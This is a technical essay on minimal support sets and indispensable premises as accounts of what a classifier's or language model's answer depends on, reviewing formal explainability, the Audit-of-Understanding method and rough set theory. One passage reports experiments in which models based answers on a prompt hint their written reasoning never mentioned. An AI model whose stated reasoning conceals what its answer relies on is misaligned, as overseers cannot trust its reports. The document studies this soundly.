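# Minimal support sets and indispensable premises as an account of what a model's answer depends on

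## What it means for a set of premises to fix an answer

A support set for a model's answer is a set of premises whose values settle that answer, whatever values the remaining premises take. A premise here is any input, fact or assumption that can take different values and on which the answer may depend. The idea comes from research on explaining classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into classes such as "approve the loan" and "refuse the loan". Researchers in that field focus mainly on minimal support sets, which stop being support sets if any member is removed. They call these sets sufficient reasons, prime implicant explanations or abductive explanations. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) credits the first formal definitions to Shih and colleagues in 2018 and Ignatiev and colleagues in 2019.

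Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to large language models in *Audit-of-Understanding*. An answer can have several minimal support sets, and they propose keeping the premises that all of these sets share. Other researchers would report one minimal set, all of them, or a score for each premise.

### A parcel and four premises

Suppose a model decides whether a parcel can ship today from four premises, each either true or false:

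- P: the customer has paid.
- W: warehouse W has the item in stock.
- V: warehouse V has the item in stock.
- L: the customer wants gift wrap.

The model answers "yes" when P is true and at least one of W and V is true, and "no" otherwise. In logical notation the rule is f = P ∧ (W ∨ V), where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The fourth premise, about gift wrap, does not affect the answer. An assignment gives every premise a value of true or false, so four premises have sixteen possible assignments. We assume for now that all sixteen are feasible, meaning that they can occur.

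Start with a parcel for which all four premises are true, so that the answer is "yes". A local support set for this answer is a set of premises that keep the answer the same, so long as they stay at their actual values, whatever feasible values the others take. In symbols, write x for the actual assignment, f(x) for the answer to it, and S for a set of premises. Then S is a local support set at x when

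> for every feasible assignment z: if z agrees with x on every premise in S, then f(z) = f(x).

Four trials are enough to find every local support set of this parcel's "yes".

| Keep true | Leave free | Can the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| W, V, L | P | Yes, if the customer has not paid |
| P, L | W, V | Yes, if both warehouses are empty |
| P, W | V, L | No |
| P, V | W, L | No |

The top row rules out every set without P, because if W, V and L together cannot keep the answer fixed when P changes, no smaller selection from them can. The next row rules out every set that contains neither W nor V, by the same reasoning. That leaves six of the sixteen possible sets, each containing P and at least one of W and V. Four of the six include a premise they don't need. For instance, {P, W, L} still fixes the answer without L. The other two, {P, W} and {P, V}, are the minimal local support sets.

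The intersection of the minimal sets is {P}, and their union is {P, W, V}. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, call a premise necessary when it belongs to every minimal set and relevant when it belongs to at least one. "Indispensable" is less ambiguous than "necessary", which has many other uses. Payment is therefore indispensable to this "yes", each warehouse is relevant but not indispensable, and gift wrap is irrelevant.

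### Local and global support

The local definition starts from one actual parcel. A global support set has no such starting point. It is a set of premises such that any two feasible assignments agreeing on them get the same answer:

> for every pair of feasible assignments y and z: if y and z agree on every premise in S, then f(y) = f(z).

A global support set is a local support set for every possible parcel. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) gives both definitions in essentially this form, for the case where every combination of values is possible.

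For the parcel rule, {P, W, V} is a global support set because the rule uses no other premises. It is also the only minimal one, because every global support set must contain all three. If both warehouses have stock, a paid parcel and an unpaid one differ only in P and get different answers, so P must be in the set. If warehouse V is empty, two paid parcels, one with stock at W and one without, differ only in W and get different answers, so W must be in the set. The same argument with the warehouses swapped shows that V must be too. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) proves that whenever all combinations of values are possible, there is exactly one minimal global support set, and it consists of the premises that are indispensable for at least one input.

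When all four premises are true, the global set equals the union of the local ones, but this does not hold in every case. Suppose the customer has not paid but both warehouses have stock. The answer is now "no", and P alone fixes it, because an unpaid parcel does not ship, regardless of stock. A set without P cannot fix the answer, because the answer would be "yes" if the customer had paid. So the only minimal local support set is {P}. The global set is unchanged and still includes W and V, although neither is needed to fix the answer in this case.

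Someone who asks why a particular parcel got its answer therefore wants a local support set, which for an unpaid parcel needn't mention warehouses. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) describes a minimal local support set as a possible irreducible answer to a "Why?" question. An engineer deciding which databases the model must be able to reach wants the global set, because it includes every premise the model ever relies on, including those about warehouses. Terminology varies, and Marques-Silva uses "global abductive explanation" not for this set but for a minimal combination of values that guarantees a given answer in every case where it occurs, such as "paid, and in stock at W" for "yes".

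Abdaljalil and colleagues write their definition in the global form. Their premises are assumptions that a language model lists as needed to solve a problem. Because the model's output can be random, they require the probability of each possible answer to stay the same, rather than the answer itself. They note that minimal support sets need not be unique. In the global form, there can be more than one minimal set only if some combinations of values are impossible. In the local form, there can easily be several even when every combination is possible, as the paid parcel example shows.

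### What feasibility changes

Both definitions depend on which assignments are feasible. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, set out the version of local support in which only feasible assignments count, and their examples carry over to the parcel. Suppose the shop offers gift wrap only after payment, so that no unpaid parcel can have L true. For the parcel with all four premises true, {L, W} is now a local support set, because L implies that the customer has paid and W meets the stock condition. The set is minimal, since neither L nor W is enough alone, and it includes L even though the rule is unchanged and does not use gift wrap.

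Cooper and Amgoud call such explanations superfluous. The explanations are logically correct, but they rely on a link between premises that has nothing to do with how the classifier decides. Calling them superfluous seems right for someone who wants to know how the model works, but perhaps not for a clerk who can see the wrapping but not the payment record. Either way, readers can learn little from a list of support sets until they know which assignments can occur.

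### Why minimal sets exist and how to check them

Adding premises to a support set always gives another support set, a property called monotonicity. To prove it, suppose S is a local support set at x and T contains S. Any feasible assignment that agrees with x on T also agrees with x on S, so it gets the answer f(x). The proof of the global case is the same, with y in place of x.

When there are finitely many premises, a minimal support set always exists and can be found by removing premises one at a time. The set of all premises is a support set, since only the actual assignment agrees with the actual assignment on everything. Starting from that set, we consider each premise in turn and remove it if the remaining premises still form a support set. One pass is enough to reach a minimal set, because a premise that cannot be removed from a set cannot be removed from any smaller set obtained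 later in the pass.

For the paid parcel, suppose the local procedure starts from {P, W, V, L} and tries removing the premises in the order L, V, W, P. It removes L and V, then keeps W because {P} alone fails and P because {W} alone fails, which leaves {P, W}. If it tried W before V, it would end with {P, V}. Bassan and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that the local procedure is sensitive to order, while the global version reaches the same result in any order because it has only one minimal set to find. When a program returns a single local explanation, its choice of warehouse may therefore depend only on the order of the columns in a table.

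Monotonicity also makes it easier to check whether a support set S is minimal. By definition, S is minimal if no proper subset of it is a support set, but it is enough to check the subsets that leave out a single premise. If some proper subset R were a support set, then removing from S any premise that R lacks would leave a set that still contains R, and by monotonicity that set would also be a support set. For a set of 20 premises, this reduces the number of checks from 1,048,575 to 20. Huang and colleagues note that the algorithms for computing one minimal set use this shortcut. Each check can still take a lot of computation, because it has to cover every way of filling in the free premises.

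Support is monotone under the exact definitions, but a probabilistic definition can lose this property. An absolute guarantee over all assignments can force support sets to be very large, so many researchers require only that the answer stay the same with at least a chosen probability. Suppose the parcel is unpaid, both warehouses are stocked, and each free premise is independently true or false with equal chance. With every premise free, the chance of "no" is 5/8. Holding W at its actual value, "in stock", lowers that chance to 1/2, because stock at W makes a "yes" more likely. At a threshold of 60 percent, the empty set passes and {W} fails, so adding a true premise destroys the support. Bassan and colleagues (2026) show that a search by single removals can then stop at a set that is not minimal, which cannot happen under the exact definitions. They also prove that a global version, which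 averages the probability over all inputs, stays monotone.

### Minimal is not the same as smallest

A smallest support set is one with the fewest members. Every smallest set is minimal, because a proper subset that still worked would be smaller yet, but a minimal set need not be smallest. Suppose the customer for a third parcel has not paid and both warehouses are empty, so the answer is "no". {P} is a local support set, because an unpaid parcel never ships. {W, V} is another, because with both warehouses empty there is nothing to send even if the customer pays. {W, V} is minimal because, with V free, the item might be in stock there and the customer might have paid, which would make the answer "yes", and the same goes for W. But it is not smallest, since {P} has only one member.

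Bassan and colleagues use an example of the same form, a rule that fires when x₁ is true or when x₂ and x₃ are both true, applied to an input where all three are true. Finding a minimal set can be much easier than finding a smallest one. For a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a chain of simple tests, finding a minimal local set takes only polynomial time. Finding a smallest one is NP-hard, and the known general methods can take time exponential in the size of the problem. Much software therefore returns a minimal set that may not be a smallest one. There can also be more than one smallest set, as with the paid parcel, where {P, W} and {P, V} are both smallest.

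### The trace and the written reasoning

Abdaljalil and colleagues use "reasoning trace" for the set of indispensable premises, which is the intersection of all minimal support sets. The abstract of their paper instead uses the phrase for the text that a language model writes on its way to an answer, and *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) uses it for the prompt, the written steps and the answer taken together. Here, "trace" means the set of premises, and "written reasoning", often called chain of thought, means the step-by-step text that a model produces before its answer.

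The premises a model names can easily differ from those its answer depends on. Asked about the paid parcel, a language model might write that the payment has cleared and that warehouse W has the item, so the parcel can ship. That text names P and W. If the model's answers follow the shipping rule, the local minimal sets are still {P, W} and {P, V}, and only P is in both. Finding this out requires varying the premises and observing the answer, because the text alone doesn't show it.

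An answer can also depend on a premise that the written reasoning never mentions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) in which models often based their answers on a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their written reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes this as a shortcut from prompt to answer that bypasses the written steps. If the hint counts as a premise and changing it alone changes the answer, then every local support set for that answer must contain it. These experiments show that reading the text cannot replace testing what the answer depends on. They do not show that written reasoning generally has no effect, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites work in which the text tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task.

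### What to report when there are several

The unpaid parcel with full warehouses has only one minimal local set, {P}, so that is the set to report. The paid parcel has two, and there are several ways to report them. One could report just {P, W}, which is enough to guarantee the "yes" but leaves out a warehouse that would have served equally well, or report both sets so that nothing is left out. The proposal of Abdaljalil and colleagues, if applied to local sets, would give {P}, because P is the only premise in every minimal set, although payment alone does not guarantee the "yes". One could also count how many minimal sets each premise belongs to, which gives two for P, one for each warehouse and none for gift wrap.

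Biradar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a loan applicant who qualifies in three separate ways: by being over 20 and borrowing for education, by having a high credit score, or by having a large bank balance. The minimal sets are {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank balance}. An applicant who hears only about age and purpose cannot tell whether the credit score played any role, even though it would have been enough alone. Reporting all three sets solves this problem for the loan, but the number of minimal local sets can grow exponentially with the number of premises. Biradar and colleagues argue that the full list can then be incomprehensible, and they prefer scores. The loan is also a problem for taking the intersection of the sets, because the three have no member in common and the list of indispensable premises is therefore empty.

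All of these reports are based on the same family of minimal support sets, and no further fact about the parcel or the loan would make one correct and the others mistaken. The dispute is about which of them, if any, should be called "what the answer depends on".

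## The view that an answer rests on its indispensable premises

An answer doesn't seem to rest on a premise if it would stay the same without it. The paid parcel ships if either warehouse W or warehouse V has the item, so neither warehouse's stock is indispensable. An unpaid parcel doesn't ship at all, so on this view the "yes" depends only on payment. Abdaljalil and colleagues turn this view into a definition for language models. They want to stop models from relying on assumptions that a question doesn't support, so they need to define what it means for an answer to rely on an assumption.

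### Listing, auditing and answering

The Audit-of-Understanding method uses three prompts. The first gives the model a question and asks it to list the assumptions, facts or subgoals that a solution requires, without solving anything yet. The list should be minimal, with no trivial, vague or redundant entries. The second prompt returns the list with the question and asks the model to mark each entry as supported or missing, with a short reason. An entry counts as supported only if the question states or clearly implies it. The third prompt asks for an answer that uses only the supported entries and cites them by number. If something critical is missing, the model should give a conditional answer or explain why it cannot give an exact one.

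Suppose we tell a model that a customer has paid and ask whether the parcel can ship, but don't mention stock. The model might list two premises: that the customer has paid and that some warehouse has the item. The audit should pass the first and reject the second, so the final answer should be that the parcel can ship if the item is in stock. Without the audit, the model might assume the item is in stock and answer "yes".

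In the paper's notation, Q is the question and G is the list of premises. The audit splits G into G⁺, the premises that pass, and G⁻, those that fail. The ideal answer is the one with the lowest expected loss given Q and G⁺. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this is the most probable answer. Since the values of the rejected premises are unknown, the formula averages over them, weighting each combination by its probability. With k rejected true-or-false premises, there can be 2ᵏ combinations. The prompts contain no instruction to compute this average, so the formula describes an ideal reasoner, not a computation the model carries out.

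Abdaljalil and colleagues also allow the model to decline to answer, for a fixed loss of λ. The ideal reasoner declines when its best answer has an expected loss of λ or more. If λ is 0.3 and any wrong answer has a loss of 1, it declines whenever its best answer has a probability of 70 percent or less.

### The definition of the trace

The definition starts from how the model's answers vary as the premises vary. Write g for an assignment of values to all the premises in G, and K(a | Q, g) for the probability that the model gives answer a to question Q under that assignment. The paper calls K a kernel, and it allows for the fact that a language model can give different answers on different runs. A set S of premises is a support set when

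> K(a | Q, g) = K(a | Q, g′) for every answer a and every pair of assignments g and g′ that agree on S.

If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, K is 1 for that answer and 0 for every other, and the condition becomes the global definition of support. The trace T is the intersection of all the minimal support sets, and its length is the number of premises it contains.

Because the definition requires exact equality, every support set must include even a premise that only moves the probability of "yes" from 0.90 to 0.89, unless other premises fix its value. Real language models respond slightly to almost any change in their input, so their traces under this definition might well include nearly everything on the list. One could relax the condition to require only that the two probabilities differ by at most, say, 0.05. Support would still be monotone, because assignments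 that agree on a set also agree on its subsets.

When all combinations of values are possible, the global form has exactly one minimal support set, and the trace is that set. Taking the intersection of minimal support sets therefore makes a difference only when some combinations cannot occur, or when one applies the idea to a single case, as with the paid parcel.

The request for a list without redundant entries also affects the trace. Suppose the whole list is a support set but would stop being one if any single premise were removed. Then it is the only minimal support set, because any other would have to be a proper subset of it, and the trace is the whole list. For the parcel, a model could meet the request by listing "some warehouse has the item" as one premise in place of W and V. The only minimal set for the paid parcel would then be payment and stock, and the trace would contain both.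 A defender of the intersection can therefore blame the list for the problem in the two-warehouse example. That reply depends on the model having followed the first prompt, which the method does not check.

### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 1 of the paper is that the trace lies inside G⁺ if the audit makes no mistakes. This follows because the answer depends, by construction, only on the question and G⁺, so each answer has the same probability under any two assignments that agree on G⁺. G⁺ is therefore a support set, and since the list is finite, it contains a minimal support set. The trace is part of every minimal support set, so it is also part of G⁺.

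The proof shows that everything in the trace passed the audit, whether or not the audit was perfect. The audit needs to be perfect only for the further claim that everything that passed has support.

Abdaljalil and colleagues then define a hallucination as an answer whose trace contains at least one premise from G⁻, although the word usually means fluent but unsupported content. Their Corollary 1 follows directly from this definition. With a perfect audit, the trace contains no premise from G⁻, so the probability of hallucination is zero.

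There is a good argument for this definition, though the paper doesn't give it. Suppose p is in the trace and nothing supports it. Every support set contains a minimal one, and every minimal one contains p, so every support set contains p. No collection of supported premises can then fix the answer. If payment is unsupported, evidence about the warehouses can't settle the "yes", whereas a doubt about stock at W may be harmless if the item is in stock at V. An unsupported premise in the trace is therefore always a serious defect. But an answer can have a serious defect even if every premise in its trace is supported, because two unsupported premises that can stand in for each other may both stay out of the trace.

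Real audits make mistakes, and Theorem 3 bounds the damage. The risk of a method is its expected loss over questions, correct answers and the method's own randomness. Write R for the risk with a fallible audit and R* for the risk of the best answer under a perfect one. In slightly simplified notation, the theorem reads

> R − R* ≤ Σᵢ βᵢ uᵢ qᵢ + Σᵢ αᵢ pᵢ Δᵢ

where the sums run over the premises on the list, and for premise i:

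- βᵢ is the chance that the audit passes it when it is unsupported;
- uᵢ is the chance that it is unsupported;
- qᵢ is the chance that it enters the trace once it has slipped through;
- αᵢ is the chance that the audit rejects it when it is supported;
- pᵢ is the chance that it belongs to the trace of the best answer under a perfect audit;
- Δᵢ is the most that withholding it can add to the loss, between 0 and 1.

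The first sum covers audits that are too lenient. The product βᵢuᵢqᵢ is the chance that premise i is unsupported, passes anyway and ends up in the trace. The loss never exceeds 1, so such an error can add at most βᵢuᵢqᵢ. The second sum covers audits that are too strict, which withhold premises the answer needed.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a list has four premises. Each is unsupported in 10 percent of questions, the audit passes 20 percent of unsupported premises, and half of those it passes enter the trace. The first sum is then 4 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.04. Suppose also that the audit rejects 5 percent of supported premises, that each premise is in the best answer's trace 60 percent of the time, and that withholding one adds at most 0.5 to the loss. The second sum is then 4 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.06. The two sums total 0.1, so if each wrong answer adds 1 to the loss, the fallible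 audit leads to at most ten more wrong answers per hundred questions.

Both sums include membership of the trace, as qᵢ and pᵢ. When the error rates are the same for every premise, a corollary replaces the second sum with α times the largest Δ times the average length of the trace. On this account, the trace measures how exposed an answer is to an overstrict audit. The bound can be too low under redundant support, where losing two premises together does harm that losing either one does not. Abdaljalil and colleagues nevertheless say that it is always safe, though it may be loose because adding up separate losses can count the same harm twice.

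All these results assume that the answer depends only on the question and the validated premises. The mathematics takes this as given, but in practice the model is only instructed to answer that way. The third prompt also contains the rejected premises, labelled as missing, so the model can read them while it writes its answer. It could also rely on an assumption that it never listed. The trace contains only listed premises, so such an assumption cannot appear there or count as a hallucination. Given the experiments in which models used a hint without mentioning it, whether the model obeys the third prompt needs to be tested. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a weak model may be too strict or too lenient when it audits its own assumptions.

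### What the experiments measured

Abdaljalil and colleagues tested three small models, Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-7B and Phi-3.5 Mini, on three sets of math word problems, GSM8K, MultiArith and SVAMP. They compared their method with three others. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out its steps before answering. Self-consistency samples 20 such solutions and takes the most frequent answer. CoT-Decoding searches alternative continuations of the model's output for reasoning, without instructing the model to reason.

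For two of the models the paper gives the accuracy of Audit-of-Understanding in figures:

| Model | GSM8K | MultiArith | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 64% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 90% | 52% | 68% |

On Mistral-7B, the paper reports gains of 4 to 8 percent over ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, and a gain of 45 percent over self-consistency on MultiArith. On DeepSeek-7B, its method matched or beat the best competing method on every dataset. The gains on Phi-3.5 Mini were marginal.

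The largest gains are the least informative. Researchers introduced self-consistency as an improvement on a single chain of thought, but here it often did worse, so a wide margin over it shows little. The DeepSeek results are also hard to interpret. The paper cites the report on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, but links to an ordinary chat model, deepseek-llm-7b-chat. The scores of 90 percent on GSM8K and 52 percent on MultiArith are also strange, because GSM8K problems generally take more steps.

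More important for the definition, the experiments measured only accuracy. The paper concludes that the method reduces hallucinations, but it reports no trace for any answer, no trace lengths, no rate of hallucination and no error rates for the audit. Accuracy is weak evidence for that conclusion, since a model can make an arithmetic slip while using only supported premises, or reach the right number from an unsupported guess. The experiments also didn't include a version that lists the premises but skips the audit, so the gains might come from planning before solving. Word problems with a definite numerical answer also tend to contain everything needed to solve them, so an audit would find few missing premises. The results give some reason to try the prompts, but they aren't evidence for or against the intersection as the right account of what an answer depends on.

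### One test per premise

Computing the trace of a single answer would have been fairly easy. The definition seems to call for every minimal support set, and there can be exponentially many of them, but a theorem removes the need to find even one:

> A premise belongs to every minimal support set exactly when the remaining premises together are not a support set.

Huang and colleagues prove this for local support sets, as a step towards a result about the amount of computation required. If the premises other than a premise p form a support set, that set contains a minimal one, which cannot include p, so p is not indispensable. Conversely, if p is not indispensable, some minimal support set omits it. That set lies within the remaining premises, so by monotonicity they also form a support set.

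So a premise is in the trace if and only if the answer can change when that premise is allowed to vary and all the others keep their actual values. Checking this takes one leave-one-out test per premise, so the paid parcel with all four premises true requires four tests.

| Premise freed | Case to try | Answer | In the trace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Unpaid, stock at W and V, gift wrap | No | Yes |
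| W | Paid, stock at V only, gift wrap | Yes | No |
| V | Paid, stock at W only, gift wrap | Yes | No |
| L | Paid, stock at W and V, no gift wrap | Yes | No |

The trace is again {P}, but this time we found it without using the minimal sets {P, W} and {P, V}. The procedure takes five runs of the model, one for the actual case and one for each change. With 20 true-or-false premises, it takes 21. A premise with more than two possible values needs one run for each alternative value. The procedure works the same way for a decision tree or a large neural network, as long as someone can run the model and it always gives the same answer to the same input.

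Trying every value is impossible when a premise can be any number in a range, such as an income. Huang and colleagues show that, even then, the test is no harder than checking whether one set is a support set. For several kinds of classifier, including decision trees and monotonic classifiers, that takes polynomial time. (In a monotonic classifier, raising an input never lowers the output. The parcel rule is an example, with "yes" ranked above "no".) It can be much harder to find out whether a premise is relevant, meaning that it belongs to at least one minimal support set. Huang and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard for monotonic classifiers. The intersection therefore has a practical advantage over reports that include every relevant premise.

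The theorem also holds for global support, the form Abdaljalil and colleagues use, but it saves less work there. A premise is in the global trace when two feasible assignments that differ only in that premise get different answers. One such pair proves that the premise is in the trace, but ruling it out requires checking every pair. With 20 true-or-false premises, that can involve all 1,048,576 assignments. If the model's answers are random, each assignment also needs enough runs to estimate the answer probabilities.

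A leave-one-out test can only try cases that can occur. In the shop that offers gift wrap only after payment, an unpaid parcel with gift wrap is impossible. For the parcel with all four premises true, P must therefore stay true when the test holds L true. The answer cannot change, so P drops out of the trace, leaving it empty. The theorem still holds, since {L, W} is a minimal support set without P in that shop. But the rule still checks payment, so links between premises can mislead anyone who uses the trace to find out how a model works.

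The proof also relies on monotonicity, which a probabilistic definition of support can lack. In the earlier example of the unpaid parcel with full warehouses, the empty set passes a threshold of 60 percent, so it is the only minimal support set and the trace is empty. But freeing P alone leaves only a 50 percent chance of "no", so the leave-one-out test wrongly classifies P as indispensable. Ma, Wang and Yu (2015) warn of a similar problem in data analysis in *Heuristic algorithms for finding distribution reducts in probabilistic rough set model*: without monotonicity, showing that a set is minimal requires examining all its subsets.

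### The core in rough set theory

The idea of keeping what all minimal sets share is much older than language models. It is a standard part of rough set theory, a method of data analysis that the computer scientist Zdzisław Pawlak introduced in 1982. The theory works on tables whose rows are objects, such as patients or shops, and whose columns are attributes. An attribute is dispensable if the remaining columns still distinguish every pair of objects that the full table distinguishes, and indispensable otherwise. A reduct is a minimal set of attributes that preserves all these distinctions, and the core is the set of indispensable attributes.

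Pawlak (1997), in *Rough set approach to knowledge-based decision support*, gives an example with six stores, where three attributes are used to predict whether a store makes a profit.

| Store | Empowerment of sales staff | Quality of goods | Busy location | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Good | No | Profit |
| 2 | Medium | Good | No | Loss |
| 3 | Medium | Good | No | Profit |
| 4 | Low | Average | No | Loss |
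| 5 | Medium | Average | Yes | Loss |
| 6 | High | Average | Yes | Profit |

Stores 2 and 3 have the same description but different results, so the attributes can determine the results of at most four of the six stores. A reduct here is a minimal set of attributes that still determines those four results. Empowerment and quality form one reduct, and empowerment and location form the other. Quality and location without empowerment determine only the result of store 4, so the core is empowerment alone. In the parcel example, empowerment corresponds to payment, and quality and location correspond to the warehouses. Pawlak describes empowerment as in a certain sense the most important attribute, and quality and location as interchangeable.

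He gives the core this status because removing any of its members weakens the classification. This justifies keeping every member, but it doesn't show that the core is enough. Empowerment alone determines the class of only three of the six stores, because stores 2, 3 and 5 all have a medium value.

The rows of the table correspond to the feasible assignments, and when no rows conflict, a reduct for predicting the result is exactly a minimal global support set. Pawlak defines the core by the leave-one-out test and states as a property that it equals the intersection of all reducts, while Abdaljalil and colleagues define the corresponding set, the trace, as an intersection. Yao and Fu (2013), in *The Concept of Reducts in Pawlak Three-Step Rough Set Analysis*, give both descriptions for any monotone property of a set of items. The proof of the leave-one-out theorem also covers this general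 case, since it requires only that the property is monotone and the set is finite.

A table also makes the global core easy to find. Pawlak (2004), in *Some Issues on Rough Sets*, compares the rows two at a time and, for each pair that the attributes must tell apart, lists the attributes on which the two rows differ. Any attribute that is alone in one of these lists is in the core. His example table records headache, muscle pain and temperature for six patients, so there are only 15 pairs. The first and fourth patients both have muscle pain and no headache, but the first has a high temperature and flu, and the fourth has a normal temperature and no flu. Temperature is the only symptom on which they differ, so it is in the core.

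Temperature stays in the core when the table gains more patients, as long as none of them has the same symptoms as another patient but a different diagnosis, because the first and fourth patients are still there. But a new row might add an attribute to the core. Tests on a sample of cases can therefore prove that a premise is indispensable in the global sense, but they cannot prove that it isn't.

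Rough set theory also defines reducts and cores for single cases. A value reduct is a minimal set of attribute values that settles the result for one row, and the value core is the set of values that all of that row's value reducts share. These correspond to the minimal local support sets and the local trace. Pawlak applies this step after cutting the table down to a single reduct, but it works just as well on all three symptoms. For the first patient, a high temperature without a headache is enough to settle the diagnosis of flu within this table, and so is a high temperature with muscle pain. The value core is therefore the high temperature, which doesn't settle the diagnosis by itself because the fifth patient also has a high temperature but not flu.

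### The but-for test in law

Lawyers ask much the same question about causes. Under the but-for test, the usual starting point in common-law countries, an act is a cause of a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. If a driver runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver would still have hit the pedestrian after stopping at the light. In the case of the paid parcel, payment passes the test because the parcel would not have shipped without it. Stock at W fails because the parcel would have shipped from V.

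For independent true-or-false premises, the but-for test and the leave-one-out test agree, but they can disagree when one premise affects another. A court applying the but-for test asks what would have happened without the act, including any further consequences. In the shop that offers gift wrap only after payment, a customer who had not paid would not have had gift wrap either, and the parcel would have stayed where it was. Payment therefore passes the but-for test, but it fails the leave-one-out test because that test holds the gift wrap fixed. The but-for result is more natural here, but it requires knowing how the premises influence one another, which can't be read from a list of feasible assignments.

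The appeal of indispensable premises is perhaps easiest to feel in questions of responsibility. It seems unfair to hold someone liable for a harm that would have happened anyway, and the but-for test turns that feeling into a clear rule. The same reasoning becomes uncomfortable when two people independently start fires, either of which would have burned down the house. Each can say that their own fire made no difference because of the other, and lawyers have developed alternatives such as the NESS test for such cases.

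## The view that one minimal support set is explanation enough

Researchers in formal explainability, who use logic to prove what a classifier's answers depend on, typically explain an answer with a single minimal support set. For example, the paid parcel ships because the customer has paid and warehouse W has the item. Naming warehouse V instead would be just as correct, and on this view nobody needs both explanations. Similarly, each of the two fires was enough to burn the house down, so naming either one explains the damage, even though neither was indispensable.

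### From prime implicants to abductive explanations

In logic, a prime implicant is a minimal combination of values that makes a formula true. The formula for a parcel's "yes" has two prime implicants, "paid, and in stock at W" and "paid, and in stock at V". Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, credit Shih, Choi and Darwiche with applying the idea to single decisions in 2018, under the name "PI-explanations". A PI-explanation is a prime implicant that the actual case satisfies. A paid parcel in stock only at W therefore has one PI-explanation, "paid, and in stock at W".

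Shih and colleagues worked with Bayesian network classifiers, which calculate the probability of each class from a network of linked variables. They translated each classifier into a logical circuit that gives the same answers, and computed explanations from the circuit. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) pointed out that such a circuit can be exponentially large and that the method suits only Bayesian network classifiers.

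Their own method, which they presented at a conference in 2019, describes the model as a list of constraints and hands the list to a solver, a program that works out whether a set of constraints can all hold at once. To test a set S, the solver looks for a counterexample, meaning a case that agrees with the actual one on S but gets a different answer. S is a local support set when the search fails:

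> ¬∃z [ zᵢ = xᵢ for every i in S, and f(z) ≠ f(x) ]

Here x is the actual assignment, z ranges over the feasible ones, and zᵢ is the value that z gives to premise i. The formula is equivalent to the earlier definition of local support, but it turns the test into a search that existing solvers can carry out. Ignatiev and colleagues call such a minimal set an abductive explanation. Abduction is reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would entail it. Here the observation is the model's answer, and the hypotheses are the values of the premises. Marques-Silva traces the recent work on formal explainability to these two teams, which started independently.

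### What a single set offers

The main attraction of this view is that a minimal support set guarantees the answer. Anyone who knows that {P, W} explains one parcel's "yes" can conclude that every other paid parcel with stock at W also ships. Darwiche and Hirth prove the general result that two cases sharing a sufficient reason always get the same decision. The indispensable premises alone don't provide this guarantee, since payment by itself doesn't ensure a "yes".

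Marques-Silva argues that many popular explanation tools lack the guarantee too. He mentions an explanation for a refused bank loan that was also consistent with an approved loan, so the applicant would learn very little from it about the refusal.

Minimality matters because even simple models can produce explanations that are longer than necessary. Marques-Silva discusses a decision tree for tic-tac-toe in which one path tests five squares to reach an answer. Two of them, the top right and bottom right, are enough to fix that answer. Using the whole path as the explanation would include three unnecessary squares, and in other trees the surplus can be arbitrarily large.

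### Removing premises one at a time

Ignatiev and colleagues find a minimal set with the one-pass removal procedure described earlier, known as the deletion algorithm. The algorithm tries to drop each premise once, and the solver decides whether it can. The procedure is much older than this field. Marques-Silva traces it to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant and notes that some authors see it in nineteenth-century work.

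The table follows two orders, turn by turn, for the parcel with all four premises true.

| Turn | Order L, V, W, P | Order L, W, V, P |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drop L, leaving {P, W, V} | Drop L, leaving {P, W, V} |
| 2 | Drop V, leaving {P, W} | Drop W, leaving {P, V} |
| 3 | Keep W, because {P} fails if both warehouses are empty | Keep V, because {P} fails if both warehouses are empty |
| 4 | Keep P, because {W} fails if the customer has not paid | Keep P, because {V} fails if the customer has not paid |
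| Result | {P, W} | {P, V} |

### The order of removal picks the explanation

The two columns concern the same model and the same parcel, so the order alone determines the choice between W and V, which is the main objection to reporting one set. Of the 24 possible orders, 12 lead to each result, because whichever warehouse comes first in the order drops out.

The algorithm can return any minimal set, depending on the order in which it tests the premises. If it tests every premise outside a minimal set M first, it drops them all, because the premises that remain always include M. It then cannot drop any member of M, so it returns M.

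A random order also favors some minimal sets over others. The loan applicant from earlier had three: {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank balance}. Of the 24 orders of these four premises, 10 lead to the credit score, 10 to the bank balance and only 4 to age and purpose. The pair survives only if the credit score and bank balance are both tested for removal before age or purpose is.

Some researchers doubt that one set is enough. Darwiche and Hirth describe a classifier that admits college applicants who pass an entrance exam and have high grades, work experience or a previous application. Greg passed the exam, has work experience and has applied before, so the decision to admit him has two sufficient reasons. They decline to say that the classifier admitted him "because" of either one, since they reserve the word for decisions with only one sufficient reason.

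Marques-Silva says that when explanations disagree, they may be different minimal sets, so the disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that any of them is wrong. That seems right about the guarantee, but in the loan example, a reader who sees only {P, W} still can't tell whether the rule uses V.

The same difficulty arises in research on circuits, the parts of a neural network that carry out a given behaviour. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites evidence that several circuits can often produce the same behaviour, and its method looks for the whole family of minimal circuits, whereas earlier methods returned only one.

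### Three ways to choose, and their costs

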